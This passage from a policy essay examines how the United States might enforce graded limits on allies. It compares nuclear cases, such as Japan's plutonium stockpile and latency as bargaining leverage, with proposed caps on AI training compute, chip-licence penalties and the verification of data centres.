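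The companies' cooperation matters most for the cloud and for private models. An embargo on new chips requires less of it, because the government can refuse a licence before anything ships. The government would still have to resist Nvidia's objections for years and rely on Nvidia and its distributors to notice where the chips were going.

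## Enforcing a limit that comes in degrees

Before Washington can refuse chips to an ally for breaking a limit, it has to decide whether the ally broke it. This is easiest when the limit forbids a yes-or-no act such as a nuclear test. Seismometers in other countries record the explosion and its date, and the government responsible cannot explain it as a counting error. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", but nobody doubted that the device had exploded. A limit on computing power is a graded target, meaning that it restricts something that comes in degrees. An ally can exceed it slightly, and the two governments may disagree about whether it has.

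A ban on tests takes effect very late, as Israel's untested arsenal shows. Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller compare red lines such as enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one, and argue that each has weaknesses a government can exploit to advance its programme while limiting the punishment. A ban on enrichment would take effect early, for example, but the government could answer that the NPT allows enrichment for reactor fuel.

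President Obama drew the line for Iran at a nuclear weapon, while the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew it at the capability to make one. Hymans and Gratias argue that Netanyahu's position treats enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as if it were a bomb. Brewer and Miller report in *A Redline for Iran?* that Robert Malley, an American envoy under President Biden, warned that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". Iran could not tell from this warning how much uranium would be too much. A vague threat may keep a cautious government well away from the line, but a bolder government can keep advancing in small steps.

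### Japan's plutonium

Japan has been under a graded nuclear limit for years. Its nuclear agreement with Washington gives it blanket consent to enrich uranium and to extract plutonium from spent American fuel, and either country can end the agreement with six months' notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Japan Extend Nuclear Agreement*. In July 2018, under American diplomatic pressure, Japan announced a plan to reduce its plutonium stockpile (Kuperman and Acharya, *Japan's Misguided Plutonium Policy*, 2018). The Japan Atomic Energy Commission also promised in *The Basic Principles on Japan's Utilization of Plutonium* (2018) that the stockpile would not rise above its level at the time, but it set no target or date.

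Japan's plutonium stockpile fell from about 47.3 tons at the end of 2017 (Suzuki and Takubo, *Japan's new policy on its plutonium stockpile*, 2018) to 44.4 tons at the end of 2025 (Japan's Cabinet Office, *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan*, 2026). This is a drop of about 6 percent in eight years, and at this rate Japan would need more than a century to use up the rest. The decline is slow partly for technical reasons, since a reactor that Japan designed to reuse plutonium has failed (AP, *Reactor reboot at world’s largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, 2026).

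Japan has kept its promise, but a change within the total might worry its neighbours. Most of the plutonium is in Britain and France, but during 2025 the amount inside Japan rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tons because a shipment of reactor fuel arrived from France. At eight kilograms a bomb, 9.9 tons would be enough for more than 1,200. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful use, so the shipment broke no rule. It also left Japan's total unchanged, but counting only the plutonium inside the country, Japan moved closer to a bomb that year.

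Washington would also struggle to punish a small breach. If the stockpile rose to 48 tons, an increase of less than one ton, ending the whole nuclear agreement would be disproportionate.

### Latency as a bargaining chip

Japan's plutonium gives it latency, which scholars often measure by the time a state would need to build a bomb. Allies have used latency to pressure the United States. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) reports that Italian and Japanese officials threatened during the Cold War to keep their civilian nuclear programmes unrestricted. Italy wanted more military help through NATO, and Japan wanted the United States to return Okinawa. In 2015 Saudi Arabia promised to match Iran's enrichment while seeking a defence treaty and weapons from Washington.

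Volpe argues that this works best for a state with a moderate amount of latency. A state with very little cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb. A state that has almost finished one can, but Washington will doubt its promise to stop. Volpe told the NPS Foundation, in *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, that leverage follows an upside-down "U" as latency increases.

A simple formula with invented numbers produces this shape. Let x measure how close the state is to a bomb, from 0 to 1. Suppose Washington believes the threat with probability x and the promise to stop with probability 1 − x. If the two are independent, the chance that it believes both is

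x × (1 − x)

This is 0.09 when x is 0.1, rises to 0.25 when x is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when x is 0.9.

In his case studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, Volpe finds that a state is consistently in the best position to bargain around the point at which it can produce fissile material. The enrichment plant that South Korea now wants would bring it to that point. Volpe also thinks that Park Chung-hee sought plutonium in the 1970s to stop American troops from leaving, which is how Habib and Lord feared he would use it. If Volpe is right, a graded programme gives a dependent ally some leverage of its own, because the ally can ask for a reward at each stage in return for going no further.

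### Training compute as a proxy for capability

Horowitz and Kahn, two scholars of military technology, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI depends on how well it performs. An agreement to restrain AI therefore has to specify what level of performance is too high.

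Limiting dangerous capabilities directly would be best, but developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it or even released it. Belfield explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that governments therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for capability. They can estimate this number before training starts, and large training runs need expensive data centres that are hard to hide.

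The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. A company that meets these duties may train as large a model as it likes, so the threshold is not a cap. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold.

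A fixed cap on training operations allows more capable models as algorithms improve, because developers can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Suppose, using an invented rate, that the operations needed halve every year. After three years, a cap of 10^25 operations would allow a model that would have taken 8 × 10^25 at the start. A country could stay under the cap and still train a far more capable model than the negotiators meant to allow. To keep capability constant, the negotiators would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10^24.

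Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time, because he wants regulation to cover only the few largest models. Rising thresholds make sense for a rule that adds duties for leading developers, but a cap meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to fall. Each reduction would need new negotiations, and an ally that had just built a data centre under the old cap would have good reason to object.

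Developers can also improve a model after the main training run or let it use more computing power when it answers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on the main run but think future agreements may have to cover these methods too.

### Checking how an ally uses its chips

Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre keeps a record of everything its chips do. Inspectors check the record, partly by rerunning some of the work, and then ask whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

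A low cap would be hard to enforce. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed on 8-bit numbers would need about 3.5 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. The new American rule on remote access applies at about 750 chips, which could do this in between six and seven months, and 5,000 chips could do it in a month. An ally with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of them to rule out a single secret run. If the cap were 10^27 operations, a secret run would take 40 percent of the ally's chip time for the year, which would be much harder to hide.

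An ally could also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might train a large model together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. They suggest limiting the data flow in and out of each group, so that its chips can still be used to answer users' questions but not easily to join a larger training run. They think verification is probably feasible with enough political will, though most methods need years of development. They have rivals such as the United States and China in mind, but a dependent ally might let inspectors in more readily, as Taiwan did.

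### Breaches too small to punish

Even perfect inspections would not solve the problem of small breaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ally agrees to cap its computing power and then raises it by 10 percent every year. Each increase harms the United States by 1 unit, while punishing the ally would harm the United States by 3.

| Year | Ally's computing power (cap = 100) | Harm from this year's step | Total harm | Cost of punishing |
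|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 133 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 161 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 195 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

If Washington considers only the latest step, it never punishes the ally, because each step does less harm than the punishment would. After seven years the ally is at nearly twice the cap, and the total harm is 7.

A government that looked further ahead could do better. If one punishment in the first year would stop all seven steps, it would prevent a harm of 7 while doing Washington a harm of 3. But a president with two years left in office would prevent a harm of only 2 before leaving, and might leave the problem to a successor. Washington may also hold off because it hopes that each step is the last.

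Small penalties fixed in advance could fix this problem. Suppose the agreement reduces the ally's chip licences for the following year whenever it is 10 percent over the cap, and restores them once it complies. The ally loses 2 from the penalty, while the United States loses only 0.5. Washington now has reason to punish a single step, because the step does harm of 1. If the step is worth 1.5 to the ally, the ally stays within the cap as long as it thinks the chance of the penalty is above 0.75.

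The total cut-off in the earlier examples, in which an ally would lose 40, would deter the same step if the ally thought a cut-off was even 4 percent likely. But in a dispute over 10 percent more computing power, the ally could reasonably put that chance at zero.

With a schedule of penalties set in advance, a president also doesn't have to choose to start a quarrel with an ally, because the penalty follows unless he stops it. The nuclear sanctions laws of the 1970s worked in a similar way, but presidents could waive them and did so for Pakistan. A schedule that is easy to waive would probably fail whenever the ally was useful for something else.

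The ally may also decide that exceeding the limit is worth the penalty. If a step were worth 3 to the ally and the penalty took away 2, it would accept the penalty every year and keep growing. The schedule could discourage this by punishing each further breach more heavily than the last. It would also need a margin for error, because inspectors who can measure computing power only to within 10 percent would otherwise sometimes punish an ally that had complied.

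### Whether AI has a sharp threshold

Some people expect AI to have a threshold as important as building the first nuclear bomb. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Automating AI research is one possible route to it. If a system could do the work of the people who build it, each version could help produce a better one sooner, and a small lead might become a large one. An ally that crossed this threshold might harm the United States by 50 instead of 1, so punishing the ally would clearly be worthwhile even though doing so harms the United States by 3.

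But outsiders might not notice when a company crosses the line. It could automate its research inside its own data centres without changing anything its customers see. AI might also take over the work gradually, doing a tenth of it one year and half the next, and governments would again have to enforce a limit that comes in degrees.

They could draw a clearer line by agreeing on a test. A system might cross it, for instance, by designing and training a better model within a fixed budget and without human help. Inspectors would have to know that they were testing the developer's best system. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure hardware that could confirm that the model under test is the one the developer uses, without exposing its code, but caution that the science of testing AI models is still at an early stage. They are more confident about whistleblower programmes and interviews. Researchers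 would know whether AI had taken over most of their work, and some might tell an inspector.

Like a nuclear test, a test of automated research would reveal a capability that already exists. If that capability gives its owner a lasting advantage, punishment would come too late. Governments would need to set the limit earlier, at a stage when progress may still be gradual and a small breach is again hard to punish.

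### Proposals modelled on nuclear restraint

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling chips the way governments control fissile material. Under the "Chips for Peace" proposal, for example, member countries would regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits, and deny chips to countries that don't join.

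Belfield's proposal is the most relevant to leverage over allies. He suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would set safety rules and check compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by coming into compliance. Belfield would first give each chip a unique ID and list it in a registry, then add random audits, and later build in features that could, for instance, confirm a chip's location.

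He thinks chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The agreement would need active support from only five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also affect few ordinary buyers, since the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

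The agency would find a country either compliant or non-compliant, even though the limit comes in degrees, so it would have to decide how large a breach counts as non-compliance. If the only penalty were the loss of all advanced chips, members might overlook small breaches for the same reason as Washington in the seven-year example. A schedule of partial reductions in chip supply would suit the agreement better.

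Belfield acknowledges that controls encourage smuggling, rival chip industries and algorithms that need less computing power. He also notes that countries outside the agreement may resent a permanent divide like the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and that China may see the arrangement as hostile. In 2024 he replied that existing export controls already created these incentives and that smuggling was small. The Megaspeed case gives some reason to think it has grown since.

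Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model altogether. They argue that a supplier cartel works only if nobody else can provide what it withholds, and that AI has no input as easy to deny as plutonium. Chips come closest, but the few companies that dominate the supply chain may lose their lead, and anyone can copy a trained model. Horowitz and Kahn would instead rely on standards and on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules for a technology that every country uses.

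Their objection about copying is strong, because reducing chip licences cannot take back a model that an ally has already downloaded. Their contrast between a binary bomb and continuous AI holds only in part, because, as Volpe emphasises, states have bargained over many degrees of nuclear capability without building a weapon. Nuclear programmes do, however, have a recognisable end point, a finished bomb, and no one has yet identified an equivalent for AI.

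Hatz defends the comparison on more modest grounds, arguing that people can learn from nuclear history what to avoid, even where its institutions would not work for AI. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one account she cites, the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Even among allies, a cap that bound France or Japan but left American companies free to keep growing would invite the same suspicion.
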